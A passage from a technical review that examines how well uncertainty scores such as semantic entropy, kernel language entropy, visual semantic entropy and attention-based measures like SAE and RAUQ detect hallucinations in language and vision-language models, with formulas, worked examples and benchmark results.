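Semantic entropy gives one score for the question instead. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal used it to detect made-up answers in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. It sorts the samples into groups with the same meaning. An entailment model judges whether one text must be true if another is. The software takes the answers one at a time and compares each with a representative of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group, and if it fits no group it starts a new one. The judge can be a small specialised model such as DeBERTa or a general one such as GPT-3.5, according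 to *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026). The score is the entropy of the groups' shares $p_k$:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

If sampled answers fall into three meanings with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their entropy is 0.90 nats. The maximum for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when every answer has a different meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score from 0 to 1, which is 0.39 in this example.

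The original version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers instead of counting them, which requires access to token probabilities. The weighting seems to help very little. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compared the two versions on five datasets with Llama 2 70B and Falcon 40B, and the AUROCs of the two versions never differed by more than 0.01.

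In either version, all groups are equally different from one another. A model torn between "beagle" and "harrier" gets the same score as one torn between "beagle" and "teapot". Kernel language entropy, or KLE, replaces the groups with graded similarities. It arranges the similarities in a matrix with one row and one column per answer, scales the matrix so that its diagonal sums to one, and computes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. These are non-negative and sum to one, so they have an entropy like any set of probabilities:

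$$\mathrm{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

If the similarity is 1 within a breed and 0 between breeds, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and KLE equals semantic entropy. If the similarity between breeds is 0.5 instead, the eigenvalues become 0.74, 0.19 and 0.06, and KLE falls.

| Score for the ten samples | Breeds unrelated | Breeds half alike |
|---|---|---|
| Average dissimilarity to "beagle" | 0.40 | 0.20 |
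| Semantic entropy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The best version that Nikitin and colleagues tested computes similarities from a network of answers. It checks each pair of answers for entailment in both directions. Each check adds 1 to the strength of the pair's link for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral verdict and nothing for a contradiction. A heat kernel, which describes how heat would spread through the network, then turns the links into similarities. With Llama 2 70B, this raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.62 to 0.76 on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems. However, the AUROC of P(true) came within 0.02 of this version's on four of the five datasets with the same model.

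### Unstable inventions and stable mistakes

These scores work best when a model has no settled answer. For example, GPT-4o mini named a made-up cookbook, then named a different book as soon as the researchers questioned the first.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested the simplest form of the idea, which they call answer instability. They took five samples at a temperature of 0.7, extracted the final number or option letter from each, and computed the entropy of the results. They counted the majority answer as the model's answer. AUROC was 0.64 for GPT-4o, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Right answers mostly had an entropy of zero, while wrong ones were spread widely around 0.5. The GPT-4o figure is uncertain (confidence interval 0.51 to 0.77) because that model made few mistakes on the 130 prompts.

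The average combines very different results across tasks. AUROC was 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on mathematics, but 0.96 on instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. For those instructions, the software recorded only whether each reply had obeyed, then computed entropy from those records. This in effect marked the samples right or wrong first, and anyone who can run that check doesn't need an uncertainty score.

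When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the entropy of the samples is zero. Fadeeva and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, which is Melbourne. All five sampled answers are "Canberra". Fifty more samples would not help, because they would only give a better estimate of the model's own distribution, in which "Canberra" has a probability of about 90 per cent. The results for semantic energy showed that such cases are common enough to matter.

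Long answers need a further step, since two biographies of the same person can agree on the birthplace and differ on the prize. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores one claim at a time. It takes 25 fresh samples for the same prompt, uses an entailment model to decide whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or is neutral, and computes the entropy of the verdicts. The entropy is zero if all 25 samples support the claim, but also if all 25 contradict it. In the second case, by contrast, the samples' average dissimilarity to the claim would be at its maximum.

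### Temperature and the number of samples

The score depends on the sampling temperature. With the logits of 2, 1 and 0 from the dog example, the chance that all ten samples say "beagle" is about 2 per cent at a temperature of 1, 24 per cent at 0.5 and over 99.9 per cent at 0.1. At temperatures near zero, every question gets an entropy of zero and AUROC falls to 0.5. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports its best results at temperatures between 0.8 and 1 with two vision-language models. A provider that fixes the temperature therefore partly determines the quality of the signal.

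Adding samples helps most when there are few. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) varied the number from 1 to 30 for Qwen2.5-VL on questions about radiology images. With one sample, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because a single answer always forms a single group. Results improved sharply up to about ten samples, and using more than 10 to 15 typically added no more than 0.01 or 0.02. Huy and colleagues also found that results levelled off at around 15 samples.

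Small samples also make the estimated entropy too low on average, because they tend to miss rare answers. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) warns of this bias. If the model's true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.90, but the average estimate from counts is 0.78 with ten samples and 0.67 with five. A threshold chosen with ten samples will therefore hold back too few answers if the system later draws only five to save money. Five samples also allow only seven possible scores, one for each combination of group sizes that adds up to five.

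When Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten answers per question from Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, 30 to 50 per cent of the short answers duplicated an earlier one. They replace random sampling with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step and ends with $M$ different candidates. They weight each candidate in proportion to its probability.

Beam search leaves out every answer beyond the top $M$, while random sampling has noise, so each has its own source of error. The squared error from the missing answers is at most $(1-m)^2$, where $m$ is the total probability of the candidates. The expected squared error from sampling is at most $1/(4M)$. The first limit is the smaller of the two whenever

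$$m > 1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}$$

which is 0.84 for ten candidates. Only 23 per cent of the TriviaQA questions met this condition. Fadeeva and colleagues treat it as a guarantee that beam search does better, but it is only a rough guide, because the actual sampling error can be well below its limit. The stronger evidence is experimental: beam search improved the consistency scores across six question-answering datasets. It needs token probabilities, so it gives up one of the main attractions of sampling. It also leaves stable mistakes alone: "Canberra" goes from five votes out of five to a confidence of 0.90.

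### Comparing facts rather than sentences

All these scores depend on the comparison model to detect when two answers agree. Hoche and colleagues argue that it often fails to, and that this limits the methods more than the choice of formula does. In their view, the model should check for factual equivalence, meaning whether two responses give the same answer to the question.

The usual tools for comparing answers made opposite errors when tested on pairs whose relation was known. A general sentence encoder, which turns each text into a vector, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the fact that mattered, such as whether Charles Darwin or Alfred Wallace wrote *The Origin of Species*. An entailment model gave an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers in which one was short and the other long. "Charles Darwin" does not entail "Charles Darwin, who published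 it in 1859", because the date is extra information, so the two answers end up in different groups. If half of a model's samples include the date and half do not, semantic entropy is 0.69 even though every sample names Darwin.

Their remedy is an encoder that processes each answer together with the question. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B, used a larger model to grade them against reference answers, and formed triplets of two correct answers and one incorrect answer to the same question. Training pulled the two correct answers together and pushed the incorrect one away. Because all three answers concern the same topic, the encoder has to use the fact on which they differ to tell them apart. Mean AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.705 when the incorrect answers came from other questions.

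The new encoder improved the results in 120 of 126 comparisons across seven scores, six models and six datasets, half of them with images.

| Mean AUROC | Usual comparison | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, all datasets | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy (heat kernel), all datasets | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 |
| Semantic entropy, WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 |
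| Semantic entropy, AdVQA (images) | 0.637 | 0.666 |

It was also about thirty times faster than the entailment model, which has to process every pair of answers, while the encoder processes each answer once.

The evidence that comparison matters is strong, but the size of the gain depends on the set-up. Nikitin and colleagues also grouped TriviaQA answers with a DeBERTa entailment model, and their semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79 with the two largest models, far above the 0.577 in the table. The models differed, and Hoche and colleagues deliberately put no limit on the length or form of the answers, which is where entailment has most trouble. The similarity threshold for joining a group matters nearly as much as the encoder. For the count-based version of semantic entropy, changing it from 0.3 to 0.7 raised mean AUROC from 0.656 to 0.751. (The published results use 0.5, which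 the researchers chose in advance.)

Entailment does better in other tests. Gautam and colleagues found that neither entailment nor a general encoder was better overall on medical images. Entailment did better in almost every comparison with LLaVA-Med, a medical model, while encoders often did better on answers of one or two words. Huy and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.783 with an entailment model and 0.685 with a general encoder on the same questions. These results are compatible with the diagnosis, since neither team trained an encoder on factual equivalence, but they show that the ready-made tools fail more in some settings than in others. When answers are numbers or option letters, there is little meaning to compare. Arana and colleagues matched such answers exactly, and they note that semantic entropy is then equivalent to answer instability.

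Grouping answers more accurately does not help detect mistakes that a model makes consistently. The trained encoder gave a similarity of 0.975 to two ways of saying that the capital of France is Paris, and 0.980 to two ways of saying that it is Madrid. Hoche and colleagues consider this correct behaviour, because the encoder is meant to recognise agreement. If a model always answers "Madrid" in different words, the encoder will lower the semantic entropy of its answers, whereas a poor comparison model might have raised it by accident.

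### Is this only clustering?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, object to the whole approach because of this weakness. They argue that the main uncertainty methods are forms of unsupervised clustering, which sorts data into groups without being given the right groups. Semantic entropy clusters answers explicitly, while methods built on networks of answers do it through eigenvalues. Clustering can measure how tight a group of answers is, but not whether the answers are right.

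They add that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. They gave science questions to Qwen2.5-32B and listed the 10 per cent that each method rated most uncertain. Of the questions listed by semantic entropy, P(true) or both, only 8 per cent were on both lists. For semantic entropy and a network method, the figure was 13 per cent. For two random lists of that size, it would be about 5 per cent.

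Chen and colleagues argue that a score that accurately measures a model's confidence in a false answer is useless as a safeguard, even if defenders of these methods can reply that the score should measure confidence and that the fault lies in the model. They also reject the claim that agreement is a good enough stand-in for correctness, because easy cases dominate AUROC and a high average can hide the errors that do most harm. They want researchers to train scores on answers known to be right or wrong, and to test them first where software can check the result, as in mathematics and programming.

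Chen and colleagues accurately describe semantic entropy as clustering, but this settles less than they suggest. If agreement had no connection with truth, AUROC would be 0.5, but it has reached 0.84 on TriviaQA. Models repeat what they have learned, and much of that is true. Chen and colleagues say that the field is caught in an internal evaluation cycle, yet they also acknowledge that researchers compute AUROC against correctness labels. Counting P(true) as clustering is a stretch, because it doesn't compare samples. The evidence is a plot in which the model's internal states for high and low P(true) lie apart, and one would expect a similar separation from any working classifier. The low overlap between methods could also mean that they detect different errors, which would be a reason to combine them.

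The objection applies fully to unanimous answers, and it is a reason to expect less from agreement in other cases too. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark. How well agreement predicts correctness depends on how often a model repeats the same wrong answer to a particular kind of question, which can be learned only by testing.

### Changing the image as well as the sample

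When a vision-language model answers the same question about a photograph ten times, the visual tokens stay the same and only the choice of words is random. If the image encoder represents a harrier in a way that strongly suggests a beagle, all ten answers will probably be "beagle". Several methods therefore alter the photograph slightly before each answer, by adding noise, rotating it a few degrees or shifting its colours. An answer that depends on a fragile interpretation of the image may then change.

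VL-Uncertainty (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) rephrases the question while adding increasing amounts of noise to the image. Huy and colleagues object that the rephrasing masks the effect of the image. They combined several phrasings with several noisy images, grouped all the answers by meaning, and checked how often the answers in each group shared a phrasing or an image. With Qwen2.5-VL, the most frequent phrasing in a group accounted for 54 per cent of its answers on average, and the most frequent image for 39 per cent. Phrasing was also the stronger influence in the other three models they tested. Sensitivity to phrasing provides little information about the image, but it may still predict errors. With Gemma 3 on one set of misleading pictures, a method that only rephrases the question had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy (0.737 against 0.700).

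VASE, or vision-amplified semantic entropy, leaves the question alone and compares answers to clean and altered images. If $s$ and $s'$ are the weights of the answer groups for the clean and altered images, it is the entropy of

$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(s + \alpha\,(s - s')\bigr)$$

with $\alpha$ usually set to 1. Suppose the clean image gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the altered images give the same weights, the score is 1.08. If they give 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so that "beagle" loses half its support, the score falls to 1.00. The drop in support suggests that "beagle" came from the image rather than from habit, and VASE treats this as a reason for confidence.

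The HEDGE benchmark compares VASE with two scores that use only clean images: semantic entropy and RadFlag, the share of samples that fall outside the first answer's group. On endoscopy images with Qwen2.5-VL, VASE scored 0.891, semantic entropy 0.876 and RadFlag 0.853. On radiology images with LLaVA-Med, semantic entropy scored 0.753 and VASE 0.725. Gautam and colleagues consider differences of 0.01 to 0.02 possible noise, and VASE uses twice as many answers because it pairs each clean sample with an altered one. Its advantage is clearest with the fewest samples, where one clean and one altered answer gave an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.75.

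### Do models show doubt when an image is ambiguous?

Visual semantic entropy, the method of Huy and colleagues, draws ten answers, each from a copy of the image with light random noise, and groups them by meaning. It picks the most typical answer in each group and computes

$$U = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\, w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

where $w_k$ is the share of group $k$, $p_k$ its typical answer and $d$ a distance in meaning. With all distances at 1, shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.54. If noise changes the shares to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the score rises to 0.66. The same change lowered VASE, so the two methods draw opposite conclusions from it. An answer that shifts under noise does depend on the image, but it may depend on a detail that the model can barely make out.

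Huy and colleagues tested whether resampling alone reveals doubt, using pictures from ViLP that contradict common knowledge and that Qwen2.5-VL had described wrongly. They converted the visual tokens into distributions over words and used the entropy of those distributions to measure how definite the model's reading of each picture was. Semantic entropy was high when the reading was vague but low when it was definite, even though every answer was wrong. Adding noise to the images raised semantic entropy by an average of only 0.16 nats on ViLP with Qwen2.5-VL and by between 0.08 and 0.09 nats in three other tests, one of which was not statistically significant.

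| AUROC | Semantic entropy | Visual semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ViLP, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| ViLP, Gemma 3 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs Are Biased, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| VLMs Are Biased, Gemma 3 | 0.700 | 0.776 |
| OK-VQA, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.758 | 0.767 |

Most of the benefit comes from the noise rather than the new formula. On A-OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, adding noise to ordinary semantic entropy raised its AUROC with Qwen2.5-VL from 0.702 to 0.761. The full method reached 0.783.

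It is less clear whether the noise measures doubt about what the picture shows. Using the same formula, Huy and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.711 without noise, 0.791 with noise only on the objects named in the question and answer, and 0.752 with noise everywhere except on those objects. So about half of the gain appeared even when they left the relevant part of the picture untouched, perhaps because any extra randomness helps to expose an unsteady answer.

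The pictures that produced the largest gains are also misleading rather than ambiguous, like the plainly blue orange. When a photograph is ambiguous, such as one too blurred to show the dog's breed, models do show some uncertainty without added noise, as Wang and colleagues found with plain token entropy.

Ambiguous images also show a limit of using AUROC to evaluate uncertainty scores. Huy and colleagues list one such image among their method's failures. The evidence in it was very unclear and the uncertainty score was high, but the model answered correctly, largely by chance. AUROC penalises a high score on a correct answer, even though a lucky guess should receive one.

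## Does dispersed attention mean a claim lacks support?

Attention dispersion, which measures how widely attention weights are spread, might help find some of the stable mistakes that token entropy and sample consistency miss. When a model writes "dog" in a caption, we would expect its attention to gather on the image patches that show the dog. If it also mentions a frisbee that isn't in the photograph, its attention might scatter because no patch matches the word.

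### Spread and amount

Take one attention head at the moment a vision-language model produces "dog", and let $a_i$ be its weight on image patch $i$ out of $n$. Then

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \qquad\quad p_i = \frac{a_i}{M} \qquad\quad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

$M$ is the visual attention mass, the share of the head's attention that goes to the image rather than to text. Hoche and colleagues used it to weight token entropies. $H$ is the attention dispersion, which is 0 when one patch receives all the image attention and $\log n$ when all $n$ patches receive equal shares. The two can vary separately. A head that puts 2 per cent of its attention on the image, all of it on one patch, has $M = 0.02$ and $H = 0$.

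Dividing the weights by $M$ is easy to leave out, but the measure is misleading without it. The entropy of the raw weights $a_i$ is $MH - M\log M$, so it shrinks with the mass. With attention spread evenly over 256 patches, it is about 3.1 nats when half of all attention goes to the image and only 0.8 when a tenth does, so the head that uses the image less appears more focused. A head that puts 90 per cent of its attention on the eight patches showing the dog has a raw entropy of 2.0, so even this head appears less focused than the one that gives the image a tenth. When the weights are divided by $M$, the dispersion is 5.5 for the even spread, whatever its mass, and 2.1 for the eight patches.

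### Heads, layers and sinks

LLaVA-1.5-7B, the open model in most of these studies, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every word comes with 1,024 attention patterns. Researchers have to reduce them to one number, and the order of the steps matters. Suppose one head puts all its image attention on the dog's ears and another puts all of it on the tail, each a single patch. Each head has a dispersion of 0, but averaging the two patterns first gives a dispersion of 0.69. For $K$ heads with patterns $p^{(h)}$ and average pattern $\bar p$,

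$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h} H\bigl(p^{(h)}\bigr) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^{(h)} \,\|\, \bar p\bigr)$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far each head's pattern lies from the average. Averaging first therefore adds the disagreement between heads to the spread within them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, measured the disagreement separately. Words with more of it also tended to have higher token entropy, whether the object was real or hallucinated.

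The result also depends on which layer is measured. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, found that the difference between real and hallucinated objects in LLaVA was largest in the middle layers, so they use layers 11 to 22. They attribute this to early layers handling coarse visual features and late ones mostly producing language. The plot behind this finding covers only two pictures. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, show that the pattern across layers also differs between models. LLaVA's image attention sharpens abruptly at the second layer and then changes little for about 28 layers. PaliGemma's stays broad, while Qwen2-VL's sharpens again at layers 17 and 25.

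Attention sinks, tokens that draw a great deal of attention while carrying little meaning, can also make dispersion misleading. *SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) traces them to the softmax. A head's weights must sum to one, so surplus attention has to go somewhere, and the first token is available at every step. A sink in the text reduces the visual attention mass without changing dispersion, but a sink among the image patches does distort it. If one patch of empty sky takes 60 per cent of the image attention for every word and the other 255 patches share the rest equally, the dispersion is 2.9 instead of 5.5, although the attention has not located anything.

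Averaging attention over heads can also hide shifts to and from sinks. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, hid each of 180 objects that LLaVA had named correctly and, as a control, hid an equal area elsewhere in the picture. In one head, hiding the object lowered the image's share of attention from 0.264 to 0.206, and most of the difference went to the first token. In another head, the first token's share fell by 0.127 as attention moved to the word being written and the text just before it. Averaging the two heads would cancel much of the change.

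Shukla and Kira propose using sinks as a warning of hallucination, because 88.4 per cent of the hallucinations they examined came within five tokens after a sink. But they count punctuation marks and words such as "and" as sinks, and these are common in captions. If a sink appears every eight tokens, 71 per cent of all other tokens would fall that close after one by chance, and if a sink appears every six tokens, all of them would.

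### Why a large object looks scattered

Suppose a close-up of a dog fills 200 of the 256 patches. If attention is spread evenly over the dog and nowhere else, its dispersion is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.5. If the dog fills only eight patches, the dispersion is 2.1. The first answer looks much more doubtful only because the dog is bigger. Several dogs in different parts of the picture would also raise the dispersion.

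Song and colleagues correct for this with segmentation-based attention entropy, or SAE. A separate model divides the picture into classes such as dog, sand, sea and sky. The method adds up the renormalised attention within each class $c$ to get $p_c$ and computes

$$\mathrm{SAE} = -\frac{1}{\log |C|}\sum_{c \in C} p_c \log p_c$$

where $|C|$ is the number of classes, so the result lies between 0 and 1. If 85 per cent of the attention for "dog" falls on the dog and 5 per cent on each of the other three classes, SAE is 0.42 whatever the size of the dog. If the attention for "frisbee" splits 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, SAE is 0.99.

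The correction can make evenly spread attention look concentrated when one class fills most of the picture. If sand fills 90 per cent of the picture and the other three classes share the rest, attention spread evenly over every patch has an SAE of 0.31, lower than the 0.42 for attention that falls mostly on the dog.

SAE also doesn't check whether the attention falls on the class the word names. If a model writes "frisbee" with all its image attention on the dog, SAE is 0. It can't help check the breed either, since "beagle" and "harrier" should both draw attention to the same patches.

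### Evidence from words in captions

For detecting errors, Song and colleagues combine SAE with the visual attention mass:

$$R = M\,(1 - \mathrm{SAE})$$

They average $R$ over the middle layers and all heads, and treat a low value as a sign of hallucination. Two LLaVA-1.5 models described 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes whose objects annotators have labelled. Software picked out the object words in the captions and used the labels to mark each as real or hallucinated.

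The combined score had an AUROC of 0.766 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.757 with the 13-billion one. VAR, the best existing method, had 0.749 and 0.747. It relies on the visual attention ratio, which is another name for mass. Song and colleagues give no AUROC for SAE alone, but since VAR comes within 0.02 of the combined score, most of that score's performance probably comes from mass.

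Li, Liu and colleagues compared attention entropy directly and found it was higher on hallucinated words than on real ones (p < 0.01). In one of their pictures, attention for the word "computer" is concentrated on the computer, while attention for a non-existent "potted plant" spreads over the whole image. Real words formed a single cluster of entropies and hallucinated words formed two, so hallucinations do not all look alike on this measure.

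The printed formula leaves out the division by $M$. The omission probably doesn't undermine the finding, because hallucinated words also tend to have less mass, which would have lowered their raw entropy.

In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed captions of 500 COCO photographs. For each image patch, they took the largest attention weight from any head in a layer, then computed the entropy of these maxima. In the open model MiniGPT-4, this entropy was higher for hallucinated words (p < 0.001).

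A small p-value shows that a difference is unlikely to be chance, but the difference may still be too small to be useful. Their other results suggest that this one is very small. When they averaged the entropies of all heads in a layer, they had to magnify the differences a thousandfold to plot them. In some layers of another model, Shikra, real words had the higher entropy. For individual heads, the differences appeared only beyond the fifth decimal place.

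The way they normalised the weights may be partly responsible. For the layer averages, they applied a second softmax to the attention weights instead of dividing by the sum. If a head puts a weight of 0.1 on one of 256 patches and nothing on the others, dividing by the sum gives an entropy of 0, the most focused result possible. A second softmax gives 5.54516, almost the same as the 5.54518 for a perfectly even spread.

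Entropy computed after the second softmax also depends on mass, because doubling every weight lowers the entropy without changing the dispersion. If Yang, Zhang and colleagues normalised the maxima in the same way, this could help explain why their entropy correlated at −0.85 with the sum of those maxima, a measure close to mass.

In more than 4,000 object mentions by LLaVA, Yang, Liu and colleagues found a large difference in mass itself. Hallucinated objects averaged about 1.4 standard deviations less mass than real ones (Cohen's d). Mass alone had an AUROC of 0.81, while token entropy, the log-probability of the chosen token and its margin over the runner-up together reached only 0.70 to 0.73.

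But the object's category and position in the caption reached 0.794 without attention data. Li, Liu and colleagues show that attention mass on the image falls as a caption gets longer, and that hallucinations cluster towards the end. (*Don't Blink* reports a similar loss of attention to the image during reasoning.) Any score that tends to fall over a caption will therefore partly separate real objects from hallucinated ones, even if it contains no information about the image.

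Yang, Liu and colleagues controlled for this. They trained a classifier on each head's attention to the image and to the first token, along with the three confidence measures. The classifier could give opposite signs to heads that shift in opposite directions. Its AUROC was 0.935 overall and 0.882 among mentions matched for category and position. Attention therefore contains information about whether an object is present, but extracting it required labelled examples and about 2,000 inputs per word.

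SAE has not been tested in the same way. Song and colleagues compared it with six other scores, none of which uses position or category. SAE scored 0.766, below the 0.794 for position and category, but the two figures come from different samples of captions.

Song and colleagues also changed LLaVA's attention while it was writing captions, pushing heads with high SAE towards the patches where all heads had large scores. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 47.9 to 24.2 per cent, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 78.1 to 68.2 per cent. A slightly stronger push cut the two shares to 2.6 and 37.8 per cent. Attention therefore affects which objects the model names, but part of the improvement came from naming fewer objects, and the experiment doesn't show that SAE identifies the hallucinated ones.

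### Evidence from answers to questions

Mann and colleagues tested dispersion on whole answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Their main set had 3,090 items: 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture, 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended prompts. For each layer, they averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens, renormalised it over the image and computed its entropy.

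The correlation between attention entropy and correctness was −0.012, with a confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.024. It stayed below 0.10 in each model family. On the yes/no questions, attention measures had an AUROC of 0.501 to 0.505, which is about chance. Counting the separate clusters of attention worked no better. In one example, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention was tightly concentrated on the dog, with an entropy of 0.32, but it wrongly answered "No".

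The attended patches did matter to the answers. When Mann and colleagues hid the 30 per cent of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. A neural network trained on LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers also predicted errors on the yes/no questions, with an AUROC of 0.725. Entropy discards most of that information because it measures only how concentrated the attention is, not where it falls.

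On the same yes/no questions, agreement between ten samples had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81, while the probability of the answer token had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.55. If the answer is a single word, agreement between ten samples is just a noisy estimate of that probability, so it shouldn't do better. Unless the models wrote something before "yes" or "no", the study may have recorded its token-level measures incorrectly. The attention figures come from the same pipeline, so they may be affected too.

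### Words in captions and answers to questions

Even if every figure is right, the yes/no result may not contradict the results from captions. A lack of matching patches means that an object word in a caption is wrong, but that a "No" answer to "Is there a frisbee?" is right.

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 questions, and the object in question is present in half of the pictures. The model's attention is a perfect signal, concentrated whenever the object is present and scattered whenever it is absent.

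| Answer | Object present, attention concentrated | Object absent, attention scattered |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 40 right | 10 wrong |
| "No" | 10 wrong | 40 right |

Attention is scattered in half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones, so the AUROC of dispersion is 0.5. It is 1 among the "Yes" answers and 0 among the "No" answers. Dispersion therefore appears useless when a researcher pools the two kinds of answer, even though it shows perfectly whether the object is there.

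Mann and colleagues report the kind of errors this explanation predicts. In about 15 per cent of the LLaVA failures they examined, attention was tightly focused on the right object. For example, the model attended only to a chair but answered "No" to "Is there a chair?" Scoring "Yes" and "No" answers separately would test the explanation directly, but Mann and colleagues report only pooled figures.

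The yes/no questions make up only a third of the main set, so they can't fully explain the near-zero correlation. For counting and spatial questions, the right amount of spread depends on the question. To count the dogs on a beach, the model needs to use several regions, but to tell whether a dog is left of an umbrella, it needs two. Mann and colleagues describe a picture of three baseball players in which the attention formed three separate clusters, another sign that the model had found the right patches, yet LLaVA answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. They also found scattered attention in about 22 per cent of correct answers, mostly to questions about a whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

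The two sets of studies also differ in method. Mann and colleagues averaged the heads before computing entropy, so their measure includes disagreement between heads, and they did not correct for object size. In captions, a score can benefit from a word's position, which is not possible with a one-word answer. The unit tested therefore explains some of the conflict, but probably not all of it. The evidence for dispersion is strongest for object words in captions, although its separate contribution there is still unmeasured. There is no good evidence that it works on its own for answers to questions.

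### Attention to the preceding word in text-only models

Text-only models have no image patches. The best-known attention score for them, RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification), instead uses the attention that each answer token gives to the token just before it. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* after noticing that this attention weight drops in certain heads when the model hallucinates.

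One example is a question about what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait. The right answer is gloves and a dagger, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote "falcon". In one layer, a single head put a fairly large weight on the preceding token through most of the answer, but that weight fell sharply at "falcon". The other heads put little weight on the preceding token throughout.

RAUQ therefore selects one head in each layer, the one with the highest average attention to the preceding token over the answer. It then computes a confidence for each token in turn. The first token's confidence is its probability, $c_1 = p_1$, and for later tokens

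$$c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1}$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability, $a_{i,i-1}$ is the selected head's attention to the preceding token and $\alpha$ is a mixing weight, 0.2 for models without instruction tuning. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and the one before it had a confidence of 0.8. With an attention weight of 0.7, the new confidence is 0.63. With a weight of 0.2, it falls to 0.31, even though the token's probability is unchanged. The layer's uncertainty is the average of $-\log c_i$, and the final score is the highest value among the middle layers.

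RAUQ uses only the attention weight on the preceding token and ignores how the head divides the rest, so it measures neither dispersion nor the total attention on the input. If that weight falls from 0.7 to 0.1 because 0.9 now goes to a single word in the question, the head's attention has become more concentrated, but RAUQ's uncertainty score rises. RAUQ's success is therefore not evidence that scattered attention signals an unsupported claim.

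On Llama 3.1 8B, RAUQ had a mean rejection ratio of 0.413 over twelve datasets, compared with 0.330 for the same formula without the attention weight. It added only 0.3 per cent to the running time. An earlier score based on attention weights alone reached just 0.144, even after Vazhentsev and colleagues improved its choice of tokens and heads.

RAUQ's benefit was smaller on two instruction-tuned models, where it used a measure based on token entropy instead of the token's probability, with $\alpha$ raised to 0.9. It then averaged 0.379 over three kinds of task, against 0.365 for mean token entropy. Most wrong answers that it rated as certain were common misconceptions, so it shares the main weakness of token entropy.

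Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez tested RAUQ on six instruction-tuned text models in *The Map of Misbelief* (2025). With all their datasets combined, RAUQ's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.80, compared with 0.75 to 0.80 for semantic entropy. They chose $\alpha$ to maximise AUROC on some of the same benchmarks, which favours RAUQ.

They also replaced attention to the preceding token with average attention to all input tokens, on the theory that a model that makes little use of a passage is more likely to contradict it. On passages that contain contradictions, the change raised the AUROC with Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.709 to 0.722. Semantic entropy scored 0.469, and perplexity, which depends only on token probabilities, scored 0.504.

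The formula suggests a simpler reason for the lead over perplexity. An average over several hundred input tokens can't exceed a few thousandths, because the weights sum to at most one. The attention term then almost vanishes, and for an answer of $L$ tokens the score becomes approximately

$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_i + \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{L}\Bigr)\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

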